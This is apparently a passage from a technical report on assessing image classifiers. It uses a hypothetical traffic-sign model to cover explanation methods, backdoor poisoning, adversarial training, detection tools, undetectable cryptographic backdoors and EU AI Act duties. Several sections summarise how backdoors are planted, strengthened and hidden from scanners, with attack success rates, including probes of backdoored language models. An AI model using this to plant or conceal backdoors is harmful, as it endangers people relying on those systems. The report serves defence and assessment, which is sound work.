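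Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result may be due to the pictures used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a saliency method could reasonably mark it for both a trained and an untrained network. They built tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient.

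This reply shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model, but it also weakens the test. If a method's result depends on the choice of pictures, passing is only modest evidence in its favour. Yona and Greenfeld themselves say the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. All the methods in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed, for instance. An assessor can use the test to reject a method that fails on pictures like the classifier's own, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that the map is right.

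### Agreement between methods

If several methods mark the same part of a picture, that may seem like good evidence that it matters. A common measure of agreement is the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the ranks that two methods give to the same region, and n is the number of regions. Suppose one method ranks a sign's shape first, its colour second, the pole third and the background fourth, and another swaps shape and colour. The correlation is then 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which is high, although the methods disagree about what matters most.

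A more serious problem is that methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In another, half of each had it, so it did not help. A third version had no watermarks.

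The networks trained on the first version learned its shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was useless. A good explanation method should therefore have marked the watermark strongly for these networks and weakly for the others.

None of the five methods did this to any useful degree. For every kind of network, they gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across the networks that had learned the shortcut and those for which the watermark was useless, the watermark's presence explained 61–70% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned the shortcut explained 2–3%. The methods assigned the watermark even more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in those that relied on it.

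Clark and colleagues then stored the same pictures with inverted numbers, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but the methods no longer agreed. Two of the five still gave the watermark extra importance. Two others, including one version of LRP, now gave it less importance than before, and the fifth, integrated gradients, gave it less for two of the three kinds of network. The earlier agreement seems to have come largely from the methods' shared sensitivity to bright areas and sharp edges.

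This casts doubt on what the heat maps contributed to the Clever Hans study, since LRP would probably have marked a conspicuous tag whether or not the classifier used it. But the study's conclusion does not depend on the heat maps, because cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car changed the classifier's answers, which no property of LRP can explain.

Clark and colleagues may also be somewhat too harsh on the methods. They discarded the plus and minus signs in the maps, which are what changed for integrated gradients when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Signed maps might have separated the networks better. In the PASCAL VOC horse images, LRP highlighted the tag for one classifier and the horse for the other, so its maps sometimes reflect the model. Still, when several methods highlight the same bright sticker or watermark, an assessor should treat this as little more evidence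 than one method would provide.

### Do people find planted faults?

The most direct way to test explanations is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people given the explanations find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all training pictures of one class, so that the network learned to use it.

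To confirm that a network relied on such a signal, they added the signal to pictures from other classes and measured the share that the network now assigned to the linked class. They called a network faulty if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every signal. This measure is much the same as the attack success rate of a backdoor.

When tested alone, the maps marked the tag if researchers knew what to look for, but they often marked it for normal networks too. On dog pictures with the tag, the gradient map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. For guided backpropagation, the similarities were 0.88 and 0.81. The methods did not reliably show reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

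Then 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
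|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model had been warned and saw concept scores, which measure how much a label depends on an idea the user has chosen to test, such as "tag". Without a warning, no group's median rating fell below 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when people do not know what to look for. That is fair if the purpose is to stop a faulty model, but it slightly understates the benefit, because people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores doubted the faulty model more than the normal one. The influential training pictures made no difference.

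Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation methods on this task and argues that some may detect unknown false signals. But an assessor needs a method that works for the people who will use it, and the study with 200 people is better evidence about whether a method does than a score for the method alone.

A poor explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw explanations, another saw none, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without regard to the classifier. The control group predicted the decisions less well than the group that saw no explanations. If Clark and colleagues are right that popular methods mostly mark whatever stands out, some real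 explanations may not be much better than the control maps.

A map also cannot mark something that is not in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports on a network trained on pictures with a planted red patch. When the network labelled a picture of a sheep as a cow, a Grad-CAM map of that picture did not reveal the cause, because the patch was not in it. The researchers identified the cause by finding the training pictures that most influenced the decision and marking the influential regions in them. An assessor needs access to the training data to do this.

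Many user studies give participants an easier task, such as rating the explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each saw 60 pictures with maps. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but not whether the maps help anyone find a fault, and higher trust in a faulty model is undesirable. A supplier who cites a user study should be able to say how many planted faults the participants found.

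### The dispute over readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model, so it must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful features, such as a person's age and criminal record, a few simple rules often predict about as well as a complex model.

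The usual reply is that even a short rule about a picture is unreadable, because it refers to pixels and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with ships. A linear model gives each pixel the same weight in every picture, but a ship may be identifiable by its sails in one photograph and by its wheelhouse in another.

Even a linear model's weights can be misleading. Suppose one sensor measures the brightness of a sign plus glare, and another measures only the glare. The best linear model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the glare sensor has a large weight although glare is unrelated to the kind of sign. A reader who took large weights to mean useful evidence would wrongly conclude that the two are related. Clark and colleagues call inputs like the glare reading suppressors.

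Designers have responded with image models that are partly readable. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) used two of them, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net learns visual parts, and a person can inspect each part by looking at the ten image patches that match it best. Post-hoc CBM describes an image with named concepts and bases its label on them. Both models still learn shortcuts. The usual example of a shortcut is recognising wolves by the snow behind them. In the paper's user study, participants marked the parts and concepts that should not matter so that the researchers could remove them.

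This seems to be the strongest argument for readable image models. They also learn the wrong things, but their owner has a list of what they learned and can remove items from it. The owner of an ordinary network has to discover a shortcut and then train it away. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for doing so under difficult but realistic conditions, with little data and strong false correlations.

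However, only the step from concepts to decision is readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, so they depend on what the model learned. But knowing which patch counted does not show what the model recognised in it. A readable version of the example classifier might use the rule "a red octagon is a stop sign", but the part that detects octagons would probably still be a deep network, and a sticker could still fool it. For traffic signs, which have few standard shapes and colours, a model of this kind is still worth asking for, provided the maker also reports its clean accuracy alongside that of an ordinary network.

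### The BSI's warning

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (January 2025), the German agency BSI accepts that explanation methods are useful for research and for improving models, but questions whether anyone can use post-hoc explanations securely and reliably to assess products or protect consumers. One aim of the paper is to alert experts on the committees for implementing the EU's AI Act.

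"Adversarial" in the title refers to the relationship between the parties. An engineer who debugs a model wants the explanation to be right, but a company that submits a product for approval also wants it to look good. *BSI* (2025), a summary by the industry association Silicon Saxony, lists disagreement between explanation methods as one of the problems. When two methods give different reasons for the same decision, the assessor has no accepted way to tell which is right. Explanations can also be manipulated.

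The warning fits the experiments well. The methods that did best needed someone who already suspected the right fault, and an outside assessor usually knows less about a product's likely faults than its maker does. An assessor can still use explanations for ideas about what to test.

An assessor can test an explanation without having to trust it or the company that supplied it. Suppose heat maps for the example classifier keep marking a photographer's tag on pictures of yield signs. The assessor can paste the tag onto 1,000 test pictures of other signs and run the classifier again. If it now classifies 870 of them as yield signs, it relies on the tag, and the maker has to retrain it. If it classifies only 20 as yield signs, the heat maps probably marked the tag because it stood out.

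## How work on one risk helps or harms the others

A manufacturer faces all three risks in the same network, so reducing one can raise or lower another. Suppose the maker of the invented traffic-sign classifier buys training images from a supplier and uses adversarial training on them to defend against stickers. If the supplier has poisoned some of the images, this training may strengthen or remove the backdoor, depending largely on the kind of change the training simulates.

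### Adversarial training and planted triggers

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, planted backdoors without changing any labels. They put a small sticker on some training images of one class, at a stated poisoning rate of 5%. An auditor can't spot such images by their labels. But the attack is usually weak, because the network can already recognise the class from the objects in the pictures, so the sticker adds little. The researchers trained two networks of the same design on the poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. The table gives the results as percentages.

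| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

After adversarial training, a backdoor that had hardly worked on ImageNet fooled the network about two times in three. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9% even with a poisoning rate of only 1%. Interval bound propagation, a method of training for provable robustness, similarly raised the success rate on handwritten digits from 36.3% to 92.4%, so a network can have valid robustness certificates and a working backdoor.

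Weng and colleagues attribute this to the patterns that adversarial training leaves for the network to use. The simulated attacks can reverse brittle patterns, so the network stops relying on them. The attacks cannot erase a sticker, so it becomes one of the more reliable clues. A trigger that removed the blue from a small region also worked better after adversarial training, although people would hardly notice it. This fits the explanation if a "reliable" pattern is one that the simulated attacks cannot undo, since removing all the blue usually changes pixel values by far more than the 8 steps the attacks are allowed.

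NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, questioned the word "trade-off" in its meta-review. It suggested the narrower finding that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that agree with the label. Later experiments support this caution.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the simulated attack and the trigger in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. With the usual L∞ attack and a small patch as the trigger, the backdoor grew stronger as the perturbation budget rose to 12/255, in line with the earlier result. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%. Training against a different simulated attack, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, removed the same backdoor with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results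 in percent.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Small checkerboard patch | Pixels moved at random | 83.7 | 45.0 |
| Small checkerboard patch | Adversarial, pixels moved | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Ordinary | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Random noise | 86.9 | 56.9 |
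| Faint picture over the whole image | Adversarial, L∞ 4/255 | 87.2 | 4.6 |

Random changes that reduced accuracy about as much left the backdoors working roughly half the time, so the search for the most damaging change matters. However, moving pixels did not work well against the faint picture, and the L∞ attack failed against the patch at ordinary budgets. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving pixels distorts a patch so much that the network cannot learn to depend on it. If so, adversarial training weakens a backdoor when the simulated changes can disrupt the trigger, and may strengthen it when they can't.

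*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports an even clearer benefit. Ordinary training produced a backdoor that worked every time, while adversarial training on the same poisoned data kept the success rate between 0% and 5%. The training errors suggest that the adversarially trained network failed to learn the poisoned images. It got 7% of the training labels wrong when 5% of the data was poisoned, compared with 2% when none was, and the difference matches the share of poisoned images.

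A defender does not know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined the two simulated attacks. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the combination cut the backdoors' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. A rival method that repairs the finished network with a small set of clean images left a success rate of 7.8% and a clean accuracy of 88.2%. A car maker can easily photograph some signs itself, so the repair method would probably suit it better, unless it needs adversarial training anyway.

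The claim that adversarial robustness reduces backdoor resistance is still repeated. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper, describes it as the general observation of earlier experiments, but only for "certain types of adversarial attacks". This qualification matters because the direction of the effect changed with the type of attack.

### Finding and repairing backdoors in robust networks

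Adversarial training can also make backdoor defenses less accurate. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that look for poisoned images by the unusual activations they produce inside the network, then remove those images before the final training. On ImageNet, with a poisoning rate of 5%, all the images these methods removed were poisoned when the network was trained normally, but only about half were when it was adversarially trained.

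Adversarial training seemed to make backdoors easier to remove afterwards. Weng and colleagues reconstructed the trigger with Neural Cleanse and retrained networks to ignore it. On ImageNet, a complicated watermark trigger then still worked 39.8% of the time in an ordinary network and 4.0% of the time in an adversarially trained one.

In both comparisons, the ordinary networks had learned from mislabelled poisoned images and the adversarially trained networks from correctly labelled ones, so the labels could account for part of the difference. The watermark was also weaker in the adversarially trained network to begin with, at 49.7% against 96.3% in the ordinary one.

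Adversarial training probably makes backdoor scanning harder, judging by the scanner failures that Mirzaei and colleagues reported and by TrojAI's false alarms on clean models that had been adversarially trained. A scanner's results on ordinary networks are therefore a poor guide to its performance on adversarially trained ones.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for natural trojans, which are triggers that nobody planted, in five ImageNet networks with different amounts of adversarial training. With one search method, the success rate of the triggers fell to 20% at an L₂ budget of 1.0. Another method still found small triggers that worked more than 70% of the time at small budgets. Its triggers became much larger than typical planted ones only at a budget of 5.0. The paper concludes that adversarial training helps to some extent but considerably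 reduces accuracy.

### Robust networks and readable gradients

Adversarial training may make a network easier to understand, because it changes which clues the network uses. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, illustrate this with an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals the label with probability p, say 95%. A large number of other features are only faintly related to it:

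xᵢ = ηy + random noise with standard deviation 1

Here η is small, so each faint feature is almost useless alone. But the noise cancels out in an average of many, and a classifier that uses this average can be more than 99% accurate. An attacker who may shift every feature by 2η can move each faint feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so that the average now points to the wrong label. The same shift is far too small to reverse x₁. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ on this task has

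robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is four points lower, but a person can explain it far more easily because it depends on one clear feature instead of thousands of weak ones.

Real images do not divide so neatly, so the theorem does not prove that a robust traffic-sign classifier must be less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues looked for signs of the same difference in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. In ordinary networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels looked like noise, whereas in adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other features that people can see. When they made large changes to an image to fool a robust network,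 the result often looked like a picture of another class, while the same procedure on an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original.

Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory". Their evidence is mainly pictures that look right to people, and they did not test whether anyone finds more faults with the clearer gradients. The study with planted faults showed that people can accept a faulty model even after looking at plausible maps. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) goes somewhat further. It finds that the gradients are also quantitatively more meaningful, and it attributes the effect to gradients that stay closer to the set of natural-looking images. Within adversarial training, however, it reports a trade-off between readable gradients and test accuracy.

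NIST seems to disagree that robustness and explanation go together. Vassilev's (2025) slides for a talk, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, list "Explainability vs. Adversarial Robustness" as a pair that developers cannot maximise at the same time. The slides give neither a definition nor evidence. They take "explainable and interpretable" from NIST's risk management framework, which lists it separately from "accountable and transparent", so the claim is probably about understanding the model rather than documents.

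Reducing one of these risks could worsen another. If a model is readable and uses a few named concepts, an attacker can see which ones to imitate. If a service returns a gradient map with every decision, an attacker also gets the quantity that most white-box attacks use. The networks that resist attacks best tend to be larger, which makes their full calculation harder to follow.

This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues, who compare two networks of the same design and use readability to mean that the gradient resembles what people see. Vassilev's claim is about the best achievable values. A developer can make an ordinary network both more readable and more robust and still find that the most readable model is not the most robust one. For the example classifier, adversarial training would probably produce clearer maps, but an assessor should not count this as evidence that the maps are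 right.

Weng and colleagues also compared saliency maps and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on patterns people can see. A sticker used as a backdoor trigger is such a pattern, so the experiments suggest that the reliance that makes the maps clearer also helps the network learn the trigger.

### Can people find a trigger by looking inside?

If transparency research could show what a network has learned, it should help to reveal backdoors. Reese and colleagues tested one simple tool, the linear probe, on language models from the TrojAI programme. They ran prompts with and without a known trigger through 40 models and recorded the internal activations h after each layer. The probe is the difference between two averages:

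v = average h when the backdoor is active − average h when it is not

For a new prompt, the score v·h shows which group its activations resemble more. On prompts held back from training, the AUC of the best layer averaged 0.935 over all the backdoors, with a median of 0.993. The lower mean indicates that a few backdoors were much harder to recognise. Picking the best of more than 30 layers by their test results inflates these figures, but probably only a little, because the AUC levelled off after the fourth layer for almost all backdoors. The best scores hardly changed when the researchers added the last word of the trigger to the clean prompts, so the probe was not simply reacting to that word.

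The probe's main limitation is that it needs examples with the trigger, which only someone who already knows about the backdoor would have. If the method works as well for images, a car maker could use a probe as an alarm in cars on the road until it has replaced the classifier. It could not use one to check a purchased network for unknown backdoors.

Reese and colleagues also tried to find a backdoor without labelled examples, using sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can name. The team trained one autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers in two models that answer questions about texts, one clean and one backdoored. Some features corresponded to ideas such as quantity or music. In the backdoored model, the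 trigger word "playfully" changed which features were active, but so did the harmless word "talkative", so the team could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. The test covered only two models, so it does not rule out that such features can be found.

A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference more closely resembled the problem faced by someone buying a model. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an ImageNet classifier with 16 planted triggers. Some were patches, some were ordinary objects in the scene, and others changed the style of the whole picture, for example by giving it the texture of wood grain.

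| Trigger | Number | Attack success rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a clownfish | 4 | 92–98% | People recognised all of them with some method |
| Style, such as wood grain | 4 | 82–100% | Remained elusive |
| Object, such as an apple | 4 | 31–43% | People recognised all of them with some method |
| Object kept secret, such as a spoon | 4 | 18–40% | Two entries named all four |

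For the 12 triggers that were not secret, each entry supplied ten pictures or captions meant to reveal the trigger. One hundred people then tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had reached 49%, and one of the entries beat it. A score of 49% is not impressive, since about half the answers were wrong even though people could choose from a list. A buyer has no such list and may not even know that there is a trigger.

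The four secret triggers were a harder test, because the entrants had to name them without a list. Of the five entries, two named all four triggers, two named three and one named only one. The entrants were experts who knew that the triggers existed. Only the triggers seem to have been secret, so the entrants could also concentrate on the right classes.

One of the two fully successful entries used the method in *TextCAVs* (2024), which came third in the contest. The method turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations and measures how fast a class score rises along it. If the score for "drum" rises with "carrot" in the suspect network but not in a clean one, carrots are a likely trigger. The other successful entry also compared the suspect network with a clean one. A buyer can download a clean network for ImageNet, or at least one that many people have examined,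 but would have to train one for a private set of road signs, and could then use that network instead of the suspect one.

The table also shows that a trigger's strength is a poor predictor of how easy it is to find. The secret objects worked less than half of the time, yet experts identified them, while style triggers that worked almost every time went unnoticed. Casper and colleagues conclude that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably "remains challenging". Style triggers are probably less of a concern for road signs than for uploaded photographs, because a passer-by cannot easily change the texture of everything in front of a car's camera.

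### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All of these tools could in principle improve, but there is a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored one that no efficient test can tell from the original by querying it. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the attacker's secret key. Undetectable means that for every such test

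| P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags the clean model) |

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer.

This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does. Another result covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It needs narrower assumptions, such as that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and it holds only for certain training methods that build on random features, so it does not cover every deep network.

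The hypothetical scanner described earlier, which wrongly flags 10% of clean models, would also flag about 10% of models with an undetectable backdoor. If 1 in 100 models has such a backdoor, a model that passes the scan still has about a 1% chance of having one. The good scores in TrojAI do not contradict this, because the test team's backdoors were more ordinary.

The theorem also means that a backdoored classifier can look exactly like a robust one to every efficient test, even though the attacker can change any input's label by altering the input slightly. If the example classifier had such a backdoor, its measured robust accuracy of 61% would not show how well it resists this attacker.

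A valid proof of robustness rules out any backdoor triggered by a change within the perturbation budget, because it covers every such change. But if a backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the weights, an efficient verifier could not certify the honest version of the model either. If it could, anyone could distinguish the two models by checking which one it certifies.

How the backdoor got into the model makes a difference. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. For their backdoor to work, the training procedure has to learn from a labelled set S which inputs contain the trigger. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a trigger detector:

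h(x) = 1 if the backdoor in Train(S) is active on x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoored model reacts wrongly to at most 5% of inputs with the trigger and at most 5% of inputs without it, the detector's error rate is also at most 5%. The attacker therefore cannot use this route to plant a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko planted trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, and when it was not, both stayed at chance.

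The argument is about reconstructing the trigger rule from examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A buyer seldom has any examples, let alone as many as the attacker used. The result also doesn't cover attackers who change the weights, control the randomness in training or tailor the poisoned pictures to a secret key, and the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues rely on such methods. The vendor of the example classifier's pretrained weights could therefore hide a backdoor in ways unavailable to a supplier who can only mislabel images, which is a good reason to check the vendor's identity and records more strictly.

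Nobody has proved that secure signatures exist. They could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 leave open whether P equals NP. The theorem would still hold if someone found a faster way to forge signatures, as long as it took more than polynomial time, because whoever plants the backdoor could use a longer key. The result about inspectors who have the weights depends on more specific problems being hard, so new algorithms are more likely to undermine it.

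An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) shows that an owner can sometimes provably neutralise backdoors without finding them, if the correct labels follow a simple enough mathematical rule, such as a nearly linear one. The rule linking raw pixels to road sign types is far from linear, so this guarantee probably does not cover the example classifier.

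Randomized smoothing offers a more limited guarantee of the same kind. Its certificate holds for any underlying network, including a backdoored one, so a trigger that changes the image by less than the certified radius cannot change a certified label. This covers only faint triggers, since even a small sticker changes the image by far more than typical radii.

### Publishing the weights

Defenders need access to a model's weights for weight analysis and most trigger inversion, and attackers need it for white-box attacks. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, weigh these two uses for open-source models. Attackers can compute adversarial examples on their own computers and use them against deployed systems, while outside researchers can look for the same weaknesses and report them. Published weights also help people find out whether a model was trained on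 a particular person's data, which can violate that person's privacy or prove that a company used the data without permission.

Hintersdorf and colleagues believe that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, particularly for large language models and image generators. This is a judgement they have not tested by measurement, and it is less convincing for a traffic-sign classifier. Thousands of researchers may examine a popular language model, but few would study one manufacturer's sign classifier, and a single published sticker design could affect every car that uses the classifier.

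The benefit also depends on people checking, and users of the Caffe Model Zoo seem to have overlooked a mismatched hash. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that many publishers release weights without the training data, so outsiders cannot check the data for poisoned examples.

Vassilev's slides call model weights "meaningless to scan". This is true for a person reading the numbers but too strong for software, since weight analysis detected backdoors very well in some TrojAI rounds. The slides also recommend scanning downloaded models before use, although this may mean scanning the files for malicious code.

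The maker of the example classifier can get most of the benefit of openness without publishing the weights. It can give the weights and training records to an independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement, and the assessor can scan the weights. An assessor who has only query access should say so in the report, because many of the better scanners need the weights.

### Measuring the side effects of defences

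Most of the findings above are hard to compare because they come from separate experiments with different data, triggers and budgets. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring such side effects under common conditions. The library covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and for most of them it includes an attack, a defence and standard measures. A user can therefore apply a defence meant for one risk and measure its effect on another. None of the 11 existing libraries that Waheed and colleagues examined could do this across different kinds of risk.

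Private training limits how much any single record can influence a model and adds noise to the adjustments made during training, to keep outsiders from learning who is in the training data. In one experiment, Waheed and colleagues tested whether it also suppresses backdoors in a language model trained on 67,349 records to classify sentences as positive or negative. The table gives the attack success rate in percent at two levels of privacy.

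| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Moderate privacy | Strict privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Private training almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records but had practically no effect on one planted with 3,367. It limits each record's influence, but thousands of records that push the model in the same direction can still have a large combined effect. The moderate privacy level reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.0 points, and the strict one by up to 7.6. An experiment that tested only one number of poisoned records could have suggested either that private training works against backdoors or that it doesn't. Results for adversarial training similarly depended on the trigger and the budget.

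Experiments with the library also suggest that robust models may be easier to copy. An attacker can copy a model by training another one on its answers. On CIFAR-10, such a copy agreed with an adversarially trained network on about 87% of images at the largest budget, roughly 8 points more than at a smaller one. If robust networks are easier to copy, an attacker could use the copy to prepare adversarial examples that also fool the original, which would offset part of the benefit of robust training. Waheed and colleagues warn that the effect may come from weak adversarial training, and their CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was only about 19% at the largest budget.

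Their library does not yet cover transparency, so it cannot be used to test whether a defence makes a model easier or harder to explain. They also do not report how adversarial training affects backdoors, although the library contains both the training method and a backdoor attack. The maker of the example classifier would have to test this itself by planting a known trigger in a copy of its training data and comparing the attack success rate with and without adversarial training. It should repeat the test with several kinds of trigger and amounts of poisoned data.

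## Deciding whether to deploy the classifier

In the European Union, the maker cannot decide alone whether a tested classifier may go into cars. Vehicles and their components need type approval before they can enter the EU market, and some of the manufacturer's duties also apply to companies that develop software for it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

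The AI Act, a 2024 law, sets its strictest technical rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and take measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 13, as quoted in RGPD's *Article 13*, requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

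Neither article sets a minimum score, so the maker of the hypothetical traffic-sign classifier could not tell from the Act whether a robust accuracy of 61% is "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a fixed minimum at L∞ 8/255 would apply equally to a malware detector and a car camera, and it would not cover sticker attacks.

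Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, find Article 13 similarly vague about what counts as "sufficiently" transparent. They say the law requires different explanations for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision, whereas product safety may call for an account of the whole model, which heat maps of single pictures do not provide. They conclude that current methods do not fully meet the legal requirements they examined, especially on whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

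### When the duties apply

The first high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

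Cars are an exception. Vehicle type-approval law is in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the Act, not including Articles 13 and 15, apply to products in that section. Instead, the Act amends the sectoral laws so that the Commission takes the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. Article 15 therefore does not directly bind the maker of the example classifier, although an assessor can still use it as a checklist.

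The 2026 regulation also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A system used only for convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. A display that repeats speed limits for the driver might not be a safety component, but a classifier that controls the brakes would be.

Buyers of other classifiers should check when the product first went on sale. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same design. A face recognition product first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale to private companies for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

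A buyer should also ask for the test results behind any declaration of conformity. Under the new rules, a system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the declaration may rest on an assessment under that Act. Providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their suppliers covering the information and technical access the providers need. These agreements would help a company trace pretrained weights, but the duty does not cover most components that suppliers publish under a free and open-source licence.

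### Which standards are finished

Standards are supposed to make such general duties specific. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each European standard written for the Act and, if it fits the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers.

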